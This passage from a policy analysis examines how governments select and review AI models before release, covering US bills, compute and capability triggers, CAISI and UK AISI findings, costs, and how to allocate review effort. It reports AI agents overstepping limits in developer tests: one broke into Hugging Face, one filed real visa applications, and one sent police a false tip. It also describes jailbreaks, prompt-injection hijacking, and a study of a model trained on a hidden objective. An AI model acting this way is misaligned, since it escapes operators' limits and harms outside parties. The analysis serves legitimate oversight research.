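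The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them. But California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company's trigger has some legal force while it remains in the framework.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, American lawmakers had proposed several ways to make reviews compulsory, but none had become law. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which two representatives introduced on 10 November. Hashim and colleagues compare the other three bills in the table.

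| Bill | What triggers a review | Who tests | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | First release of a covered model, or release after a substantial modification | NSA | Developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Use inside the company as well as release | Government evaluators based in the companies | Commerce Secretary can block it |
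| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Duties set by the size of the developer, at least in the first version | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

The bills differ most on when review should happen. A rule that applies only from release comes too late if a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Of the four bills, the SAFE AI Act addresses this risk most directly, because it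 would require tests before a company uses a model internally. It would also allow CAISSI to limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. But most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

The bills also differ on who should do the testing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His bill gives the NSA 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This review is broader than the executive order's benchmark, which measures only cyber capabilities.

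If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. This protects developers from a slow regulator, but an overloaded NSA would let models through unreviewed, and these might well be the complicated ones that take longest to test. Under MONITOR's approval rule, an overloaded system would delay releases instead. The choice between these rules matters most when reviewers are short of staff, as most of the inspectorates described earlier were.

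In the original version of the FRONTIER Act, duties such as independent audits and incident reports depended on the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has reworked the bill since July, so far without the formal support of her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her changes include audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

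In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill would be weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today.

### Does training compute predict danger?

Compute has several advantages as a trigger for review. Because it is expensive, developers plan it in advance and know early whether a model will be covered. A regulator can check a developer's figure against records of chips and electricity. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so the threshold tends to cover those models while exempting most small companies and university researchers.

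But the compute used to train a model does not measure what the model can do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, competed with the leading American models of its time. According to its developer, it activates 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A small model that specialises in designing proteins or finding software flaws could be even further below both thresholds and still be more dangerous in its field than a much larger chatbot.

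Better training methods make the problem worse every year by reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose, as an invented rate, that this compute falls to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in the third year. It would fall below California's threshold within a year and below the EU's within three. Any dangerous ability would be just as dangerous in the third year, and many more developers could afford to train a model that has it.

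Training compute also leaves out the compute that people spend when they use a model. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then 50 attempts give it a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can buy that improvement without further training. A model can also think for longer before it answers, or work with other programs, without changing the number used in the law.

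Later modifications are a partial exception, because California adds their compute to the total. But using a small amount of extra training to remove a model's safeguards barely raises the total, even though it may greatly increase the risk.

The threshold can also cover harmless models. A developer may use 10²⁶ operations to train a model that turns out mediocre, and as chips get cheaper, more ordinary models will cross a fixed threshold. Having to publish a safety report on such a model is a nuisance, but a 60-day wait before release could take up a large share of its useful life.

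Supporters reply that compute should only be a first filter. A legislature can raise or lower the threshold, and the EU can handle exceptions by designating models that fall below it. This is a good argument for using compute to decide who must submit a model for a cheap test, but a weak one for a rule with no second stage, because a model below the threshold then gets no test that could show the filter was wrong.

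### Are capability tests better?

A test of hacking ability measures the danger much more directly than compute does, as past violations did for Boston's restaurants. It also works equally well for small and large models, and can detect effects of new training methods that a compute threshold misses.

Somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether it needs a full review. Reviewers can use a cheap benchmark to choose which models get the expensive full review, as Ofsted does with its light visits. If the benchmark costs 5% as much as a full review and 20% of models reach the threshold, the two stages together cost about a quarter as much as a full review of every model.

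But a benchmark can miss danger for several reasons. The one in Executive Order 14409 measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone build a biological weapon would not reach its threshold. A tester who allows one attempt at each task may underestimate what the model can do for an attacker who runs it 50 times. A result may also go out of date if the developer later gives the model new tools or trains it further. The American AI Security Act partly addresses this last problem by requiring another review after a substantial modification, although someone will have to decide what "substantial" means.

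Selecting models by capability alone can also pick out ones that pose little danger. The skills that help an attacker find a flaw in a hospital's computers also help the hospital fix it. A very capable model with strong safeguards and only a few trusted users may be safer than a weaker one that anybody can download and alter. Defenders of capability triggers can answer that reviews are meant to examine those safeguards, so selecting a model doesn't imply that it is dangerous.

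A capability trigger need not lead to a full review. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran under which the Commerce Department would designate models by capability, after consulting developers and researchers. Developers would then have to report dangerous incidents within seven days. Designating too many models under the bill would impose little burden until an incident occurred, so the threshold can safely be lower than one that delays a release.

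### Use, reach and revenue

Choosing systems for review from a list of uses can catch risks that measures of compute and hacking ability miss. A tiny model that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants does serious harm, even though it would score zero on a cyber benchmark. In such cases, the part of a risk score that measures consequences depends almost entirely on where the system is used.

The list works badly for general-purpose models, because developers cannot know every use in advance and criminals will not declare how they intend to use a model. It can also cover simple software used in a listed area, which is why the EU Act has exemptions. But developers judge for themselves whether their systems are exempt, and they save money by deciding that they are. Random checks of systems declared exempt would show how often developers' decisions are wrong.

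China in effect selects systems for review by how many people can use them. That number is a reasonable guide to how far a harmful answer could spread, but it is little help in predicting harm that a single user could cause, such as an attack on a power grid.

Revenue is an even less direct guide to danger. It mainly shows whether a company can afford to comply, and perhaps how many people use its products. A start-up with rich investors and no sales could build a dangerous model, as could a developer that gives its models away. The cost of reaching a given level of ability now falls faster than it used to, which weakens the usual argument that very few companies without large revenues can afford frontier training.

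Revenue can be a particularly bad criterion for choosing which systems to review before release. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require companies to be able to shut down certain AI systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Taken literally, no new system could meet the revenue test on its launch day. That may be acceptable for a power to shut down widely sold products, but it would defeat the purpose of a pre-release review.

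The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured tests, but the breach involved an unreleased model and began inside a test.

### Regulating developers instead of models

A breach by an unreleased model is also a reason to choose companies to oversee and examine everything they do. An inspector with access to the company can look beyond the finished model seen in a pre-release review and ask who may use unfinished models, how staff contain dangerous tests and whether managers act on warnings. One answer may apply to dozens of models, and the company cannot avoid the question by splitting a large upgrade into several small ones.

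The list of frontier developers is also short and fairly stable, while models change every few months. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an advocacy group, supports compulsory audits of every frontier developer. Its US policy director, Nat Purser, told the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. If she is right, a short test of each model will reveal less over time, and evidence about how the company works will matter more.

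In September, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors. In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord covers only developers that chose to sign it.

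Representative Pramila Jayapal would go much further. Under her proposed National AI Charter Act, every AI company would need a public charter to operate, and high-risk systems would also need approval before release. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. The proposal is still an outline, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that it doesn't define "AI company". Without a definition, it is unclear whether a bank that trains a model to detect fraud would need a charter.

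The objections to regulating developers mostly mirror those to regulating models. A careful company can still produce a dangerous model, which an average for the whole organisation may hide. A list of large developers misses new companies and anyone who modifies a model after downloading it. A large developer may also release many minor products that don't deserve as much attention as its best model.

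The two approaches can be combined. The Paris MoU gives a ship risk points if its company performs poorly, but inspectors still board the ship. A similar rule for AI could use a developer's size or spending to decide whether it must admit auditors, and each model's abilities to decide when that model needs a full review. The rule would still need a separate trigger for people who alter a model after its release, since neither the developer's audit nor the original model's test covers their changes.

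## What have reviews of AI systems found, and what do they cost?

Most reviewers of AI models publish the number of models they tested or some of the problems they found, but seldom both, so outsiders can rarely work out how often the tests find problems. Automated scans and desk studies give fuller figures, but mostly for problems other than the ones that worry governments.

### More than 40 American evaluations

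CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026, tests models for abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had updated their 2024 agreements with the centre, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed new ones.

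The announcement did not include the number of evaluations that found a problem, or a definition of one evaluation. Testing one model for hacking and then for biology might count as one evaluation or two. Even if all 40 had found no problem, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 7% on the share of models with a problem.

Most of the results CAISI did publish were about Chinese models that anyone could already download. In 2025 it compared several DeepSeek models with American ones, and NIST reported that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost and security. With a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In November 2025 the centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of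 its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

The last of these evaluations covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the leading American models, although DeepSeek's own technical report had made it look competitive with them. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, and NIST reported that the model did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had left out, including hacking and software engineering. This is a good argument for outside testing, because a developer can choose benchmarks on which its model does well, though this review came too late to affect the release.

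The main exceptions are two reports from late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In the Claude test, the American team bypassed the model's safeguards in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public. Two reports and results for a handful of Chinese models are a poor sample of more than 40 evaluations. Officials also chose which results to publish, so we can't infer from them what the other evaluations found.

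### What did the reviews change?

The best-documented finding from an American review concerns ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in it. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could take control of the computer it was using in about half of attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

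CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it found these flaws by attacking the released product. Customers were exposed until the fix, though probably for less time than if nobody had looked. The case is still a clear success, and it suggests that a review shouldn't necessarily end at launch.

Evidence of CAISI's influence in 2026 is harder to find. Developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model that describes how they and others tested it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI may still have found some, because some of its testing takes place in classified settings and a developer may be unable to describe the results.

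The US government imposed the export controls on Mythos and Fable, and also delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. But according to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved in these decisions. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline, and its results apparently had little effect on an argument between senior officials and business leaders. So the number of delayed models would be a bad measure of what the tests found.

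### After publication stopped

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the new executive order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reported that testing continued internally. White House officials had already told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements.

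Publication of the reports had not resumed by November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre had no permanent head, and members of Congress had been asking since August why publication had stopped. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the wider testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but officials then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

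Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how testers broke a safeguard, or of which systems a model can attack, could help criminals before the developer has fixed anything. But the government could publish the number of models tested, the number with a serious problem and the number that developers changed as a result, without revealing how to attack any of them. Port authorities publish much more than this about ships. Without such totals, nobody outside the government can tell whether American testing finds more or fewer problems now than it did in May.

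### Why testers nearly always break the safeguards

UK AISI has published more about its results. They cover two kinds of findings, safeguards that testers can break and capabilities that cross a danger threshold, and reviews turn these up at very different rates.

The institute had tested more than 30 leading systems when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, and it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on nearly any forbidden request in a given area, such as questions about biological weapons.

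This high yield is not very surprising, because the safeguards have to stop every attack and testers can keep trying until one works. Suppose (with invented figures) that each new idea has a 2% chance of breaking a safeguard. A team that tries 200 independent ideas then has a 98% chance of success. If the developer makes the safeguard ten times stronger, so that each idea has a 0.2% chance, the same team's chance falls to 33%. But a team with time for 2,000 ideas would again have a 98% chance, so whether a model passes depends heavily on how long the testers keep trying.

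The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is a better measure of protection than the share of models that fail. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. Both models failed, but the second was far better protected. Its safeguards would stop most casual users and give the developer more time to notice an attacker and close the account.

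These findings are useful because developers can often act on them quickly, by blocking the method or training the model to resist it. But they are little evidence of how dangerous the model's underlying capabilities are, because a jailbreak that produces a recipe for a weapon matters only if the recipe would work.

### Crossing a danger threshold

To test for a dangerous capability, reviewers have to decide what level of ability would be dangerous and then measure whether the model reaches it. The UK AI Security Institute described this as unfinished work in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote before changing its name in February 2025. It hoped to link each dangerous level to a set of tests and decide in advance which results would show that a model had reached it. It also thought the science was too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe.

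For the first few years, tests for dangerous capabilities found almost none that crossed developers' thresholds. Developers had set most of these thresholds beyond what existing models could do, so that crossing one would serve as a warning. The first important exceptions were in biology. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT Agent in July.

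Both companies called this a precaution. Saying "we cannot rule it out" flags a possible danger, and nobody knows how many such flags are correct. Finding out would require measuring how much further novices get in a real laboratory with the model than without it, which takes months and raises safety problems of its own.

The change was easier to see in hacking. UK AISI has built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had finished it. The result shows that a yield of zero can quickly become out of date. The simulated network had no defenders, though, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-protected company.

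Suppose a reviewer had given a test like this to 30 earlier models and none had passed, but the next one did. After the first 30, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on prevalence at about 10%. The calculation would be correct, but it assumes that each model is a random draw from an unchanging population, and new frontier models are generally more capable than old ones. Once one model crosses a threshold, its successors will probably cross it too, so the yield at that threshold can go from nearly 0% to nearly 100% within a few releases. After that, the useful questions are how well the safeguards work and whether the model has reached the next threshold.

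### Which models the British testers can see

In its early work, UK AISI chose systems that it expected to match or beat the best available, using training compute as one guide. It accepted that this could miss other dangerous systems. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it depended on developers to agree to the test.

That dependence became a problem in autumn 2026. In September the institute published a letter reporting Anthropic's statement that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. According to The Indian Express, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the institute was testing the latest models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

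Missing a model matters more here than missing a ship does in port inspection. If governments and developers hold back models for being unusually capable, British testers will never see some of the models most likely to cross a threshold, and the institute's yield could fall while the danger grows.

### Scanning every model on a public hub

Hugging Face hosts well over a million downloadable models, far too many for people to review, so automated scanners check the files, mainly for malicious code. Many older models come in a format called pickle, which contains instructions that a computer carries out when it loads the file. An attacker can take control of a user's computer by adding an instruction that connects it to the attacker's own machine.

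Two published counts give very different impressions of how common this is.

| Scan | What it covered | What it found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, by April 2025 | 1.41 million model repositories | 51,700 models with an "unsafe" or "suspicious" file | 3.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | More than 705,000 models | 91 malicious models | 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700 |

Protect AI sells security software and scans Hugging Face under a partnership. In *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran their own scanner for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Some of the researchers worked for Ant, so the study isn't wholly independent of industry, but they had less reason than Protect AI to report a large number.

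Most of the nearly 300-fold gap probably comes from what each team counted. A file can be "unsafe" because it contains a kind of instruction that attackers use, even if its author had a good reason to include it. JFrog, another security company, claimed in 2025 that more than 96% of the flags from existing scanners on Hugging Face were false alarms. JFrog was promoting its own scanner at the time, so its figure also needs some caution.

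The claim is still believable because the base rate is low. If one model in 7,700 is malicious, a scanner that catches every malicious model and wrongly flags only 1% of safe ones will have a predictive value of about 1.3%, so someone has to deal with about 77 false alarms for each malicious model it finds.

A scan costs so little that the low yield may not matter. At an invented price of one cent per model, finding one malicious file would cost $77. Checking the false alarms costs more. If an analyst spends 20 minutes on each, that takes about 26 hours of work for every malicious file found. A hub can avoid most of that work by showing users a warning and letting them decide, but users who see many false warnings will learn to ignore them.

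Scanners also miss some malicious files. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face whose creators had packed the malicious files in an unusual way. The site's scanner did not flag them, but the harmful code still ran when someone opened the models. For new models, a better solution is a file format such as safetensors, which stores the model's numbers and leaves no place for code of this kind, so there is much less to inspect.

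These scans do not test how a model behaves, so a scanner would pass a model that could plan a cyberattack if its file was clean. The scans are good evidence that mass screening can be cheap and worthwhile for faults that a computer can recognise, but they are not evidence of how often a review of dangerous capabilities would find something.

### Sorting biology tools in stages

Researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two policy research organisations, were more selective in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They studied specialised programs for tasks such as designing proteins or predicting the properties of a virus. These tools help to develop medicines and vaccines, but some could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The researchers compiled a long list of tools, then chose the most advanced for a detailed assessment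 of what each could contribute to misuse and how easy it was to obtain.

| Stage | Tools | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | About 1,100 | – |
| Assessed in detail | 57 | 5% |
| Rated "red", meaning that action is needed | 13 | 23% |
| Rated red and fully open for anyone to use | 8 | 62% |

The yield is 23% per detailed assessment but only 1.2% per tool identified. Choosing which tools to assess spared the researchers more than 1,000 detailed assessments, most of which would presumably have found little of concern.

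The number of red tools they missed is harder to estimate. If just 1% of the tools they did not assess were also red, they missed about 10, nearly as many as the 13 they found. An older or less impressive tool might still be good at one dangerous task. Assessing a random 50 of the remaining tools in detail would have given a rough check on this, but would have nearly doubled the work.

A red rating is an expert judgement about possible misuse. It doesn't mean that anyone has used the tool to cause harm or that a laboratory test has confirmed the danger, so the 23% is not comparable with the share of ships that inspectors detain. Restricting the eight fully open tools now would not recover the copies that people have already downloaded.

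### Budgets and staff

Press reports disagree about CAISI's budget, mainly because some leave out a second source of money. For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the statement accompanying the spending law allowed "up to $10,000,000" for the centre out of at least $55 million for AI work at NIST, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received the same amount in each of the two previous years.

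The government's Technology Modernization Fund separately awarded it $10 million in July 2024 (GSA, *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, 2024). Transformer adds half of this award to the yearly $10 million, for a 2026 total of about $15 million. The Associated Press counts only the yearly $10 million.

The same difference explains why two comparisons with Britain give different ratios. Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times the funding, which implies a little under $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times the staff, so by Transformer's ratio it spends nearly twice as much per employee, perhaps because it pays for more computing and outside research.

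A larger budget might not get the American centre more testers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that testing experts could easily earn more at private companies. A House bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know what it would require.

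### The cost of one review

The centre's yearly funding totalled about $26 million between October 2023 and early May 2026, and the modernisation fund could have added up to $10 million. Dividing by 40 evaluations gives a rough cost to the American government of $650,000 to $900,000 each.

This figure probably overstates the centre's own spending on an average evaluation, because the same money also paid for research and standards work. But it leaves out evaluators from other agencies, who often take part, and everything the developer spends on preparing a model and answering questions. The average may also combine a few large projects with many quick ones.

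Automated tests alone cost very little. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had AI agents make 21,730 attempts at tasks, using nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. That is less than $2 per attempt, or roughly $500 to test one model on one benchmark. The price covers running the models but not the months people spent writing the tasks. A difficult hacking test can cost far more to run because the agent works for much longer.

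Human time makes the deeper tests expensive. UK AISI's early plan had three tiers:

| Tier | What testers do | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days |
| Standard | Tailored attacks, with some work by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full attacks by experts, sometimes with studies of how much a model helps people | Several weeks |

A worrying result in one tier triggers testing in the next. Like Ofsted's light visits, this saves money, but if a light test misses a problem, nobody runs the test that would have found it. UK AISI said it was an open question how well results in one tier predict results in the next.

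Reviewing models in tiers could also take too long. Executive Order 14409 allows the US government up to 30 days with a model. If each tier has to wait for the one before, the first two could take between 10 days and nearly three weeks. A model that raised serious concerns would then need several more weeks of testing, so the 30 days would often run out before testing was finished on the models that most needed it.

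Agents also take longer to check than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, while a serious mistake might lie in one of the steps along the way. A person or another AI system therefore has to read the whole record. Skipping this makes a review cheaper but lowers its sensitivity.

Whether a review is worth these prices depends on that sensitivity, which very few studies have measured. To measure it, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. Four teams and one model are too few to establish a general rate, but the result suggests that the access a developer grants can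 matter as much as the reviewer's skill.

### Incidents before release

Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing their own systems. The break-in at Hugging Face in July began inside an OpenAI test. In September, Anthropic disclosed what CBS News described as the fourth AI hacking incident of its kind.

Others involved no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Officials processed none of them, and the department said its systems had not been compromised. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about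 a homicide to the Philadelphia police.

A check at release comes too late to prevent incidents like these, so any harm they do doesn't count as avoidable in the break-even formula. If a quarter (an invented share) of the expected harm from a dangerous model occurred during development, the $1 million review from the earlier example could save at most $375 million for each problem it detected, instead of $500 million. Its break-even prevalence would rise from 0.4% to about 0.53%.

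That increase is small, so the incidents are not a strong argument for abolishing checks at release. A model that submits a real form when a practice one fails might do the same for a customer, and a reviewer could learn a lot from records of such an event. The conclusion is different for a developer that uses a powerful model internally for months or never releases it, because most of the harm could come before the review, or there might be no review.

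Reviewers could also learn about an incident too late. The model sent the false tip in July, Anthropic noticed it in late September and the police heard about it in early October. A 30-day review that began on the day of the tip would have ended about a month before Anthropic noticed it. If the reviewers had asked for every incident on record, Anthropic could have answered honestly and still left this one out.

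Testing can itself cause harm. Testers often remove a model's safeguards and give it a difficult task, which is the right way to discover what it can do but makes an accident more likely if the test environment is connected to the internet. Government reviewers also work with weakened safeguards. Requiring more tests would therefore add some risk unless the testers could contain the model, and estimates of an inspection's cost should include the expected damage from accidents as well as staff and computing.

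American agencies have begun to define what counts as an incident. In October, NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published voluntary guidance on training and testing advanced agents. According to Hoefer, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if this affects nobody outside the company. An event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident is a near-miss. The definition excludes events in which an outsider deliberately tricked the agent.

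A common definition lets agencies add up reports from different companies, but they will also need to know how many test runs the reports cover. Twenty visa applications would suggest that a model often ignores its limits if they came from 100 runs, but only rarely if they came from a million. Companies that test more, or search their records more carefully, will also report more incidents, so the most careful developer could appear to be the most dangerous unless companies report the number of runs and how many of the records they checked.

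## How should limited review capacity be divided among AI systems?

Reviewers publish too few figures to work out the best use of their time, but an invented example can show what the answer depends on. Suppose developers release 60 AI systems in a year, and 6 of them have a serious fault. The reviewing body has 120 reviewer-weeks, where a reviewer-week is one person's work for one week. A full review takes 10 reviewer-weeks and finds 80% of serious faults. A light screen takes half a reviewer-week and only shows which systems look worst.

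Full reviews of all 60 would take 600 reviewer-weeks, five times what the body has, so it must choose.

| Plan | Full reviews | Faulty systems among them | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews at random | 12 | 1.2 | about 1 |
| Full reviews of the top 12 in a good ranking | 12 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Screen all 60, then review the 9 worst (good screen) | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Screen all 60, then review the 9 worst (screen no better than chance) | 9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

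Screening every system takes 30 reviewer-weeks, as much time as three full reviews. The screen still finds more faults than a lottery if it places two faulty systems among the nine it rates worst, because full reviews of those nine would then find 1.6 faults on average. To do better than the ranking, it has to place five there. A screen may therefore add little for a body that already has a good ranking, perhaps based on training compute and the results of earlier models, but even a mediocre screen would help a body that knows nothing about the systems.

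Light tests can at least distinguish between released systems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, runs on leading models. In one, attackers hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attacks, they compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and one of Nvidia's open models 94.3% of the time. That spread is wide enough to rank models by, but the results don't show whether the models that do badly also have the rarer faults that a full review looks for, and the value of the screen in the example depends on that.

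A low-cost test may be better at clearing systems than at picking out dangerous ones. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) give the example of HonestCyberEval, a low-cost hacking test that points the model to the code containing a planted flaw. A model that clearly fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but one that succeeds may still be harmless in practice, where nobody points out the flaw. They suggest moving to more realistic tests only if the result is unclear or worrying, much as in UK AISI's tiers. The screen in the invented example is also used mostly to clear systems, since 51 of the 60 have to be set aside.

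The screen also has to resemble real use. Anthropic argued in November that single-prompt tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A screen that used only these tests would clear a model that refuses a harmful request at first but agrees when the user rephrases it.

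### What one random review costs and teaches

Suppose the body gives one of its nine full reviews to a system drawn at random from those outside the eight worst. If the nine worst are all equally likely to be faulty, dropping one of them loses 0.44 faults on average (5/9 × 0.8) and the random review adds about 0.02, so the total falls from 4 to about 3.6. The true loss is probably smaller, because the body would drop the least suspicious of the nine. If the screen is no better than chance, the random review finds as many faults on average as the review it replaces.

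Reviewing some systems at random helps the body find out whether its screen is good at picking out faulty ones. If nine reviews of screened systems find four faults, the screen could be good and faults rare, or the screen could be useless and more than half of all systems faulty. A random review would find a fault about 2% of the time in the first case and 44% of the time in the second. One random review that finds no fault is weak evidence that the screen works, but five in a row would happen only about 5% of the time if the screen were useless.

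At one random review a year, that takes five years. Random reviews are even less informative when the nine main reviews find almost nothing. Even if one system in ten is faulty and the screen has missed most of the faulty ones, a random review has only an 8% chance of finding a fault. Planting known faults in a few test systems would show much sooner whether the screen works, at least for faults of that kind.

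### Counting harm instead of faults

So far, every fault in the example has been equally bad. If the harms differ, so does the value of each review. Assume that a serious fault in one very capable model would do $10 billion of avoidable harm, that a fault in any of the other 59 systems would do $50 million, and that each system has a one-in-ten chance of a fault. A full review of the capable model prevents $800 million of expected harm (0.1 × 0.8 × $10 billion), and a full review of any other system prevents $4 million.

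The body should review the capable model first, but it also has to decide when to stop. Each further review helps only by finding faults the earlier ones missed. If each finds 80% of the remaining faults, the second review is worth $160 million, the third $32 million, the fourth $6.4 million and the fifth $1.3 million. The fifth is worth less than a first review of another system, so the capable model should get four of the twelve reviews.

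That result depends heavily on the 80%. The *k*th review of the capable model is worth more than the first review of another system if:

harm ratio > 1 / (1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1)

Here *s* is the share of remaining faults that each review finds. The harm ratio, which is 200 in the example, is the expected harm from the capable model divided by the expected harm from another system.

| Share of remaining faults each review finds | Reviews for the capable model, out of 12, at a harm ratio of 200 | Harm ratio above which it deserves more than half the reviews |
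|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 15,625 |
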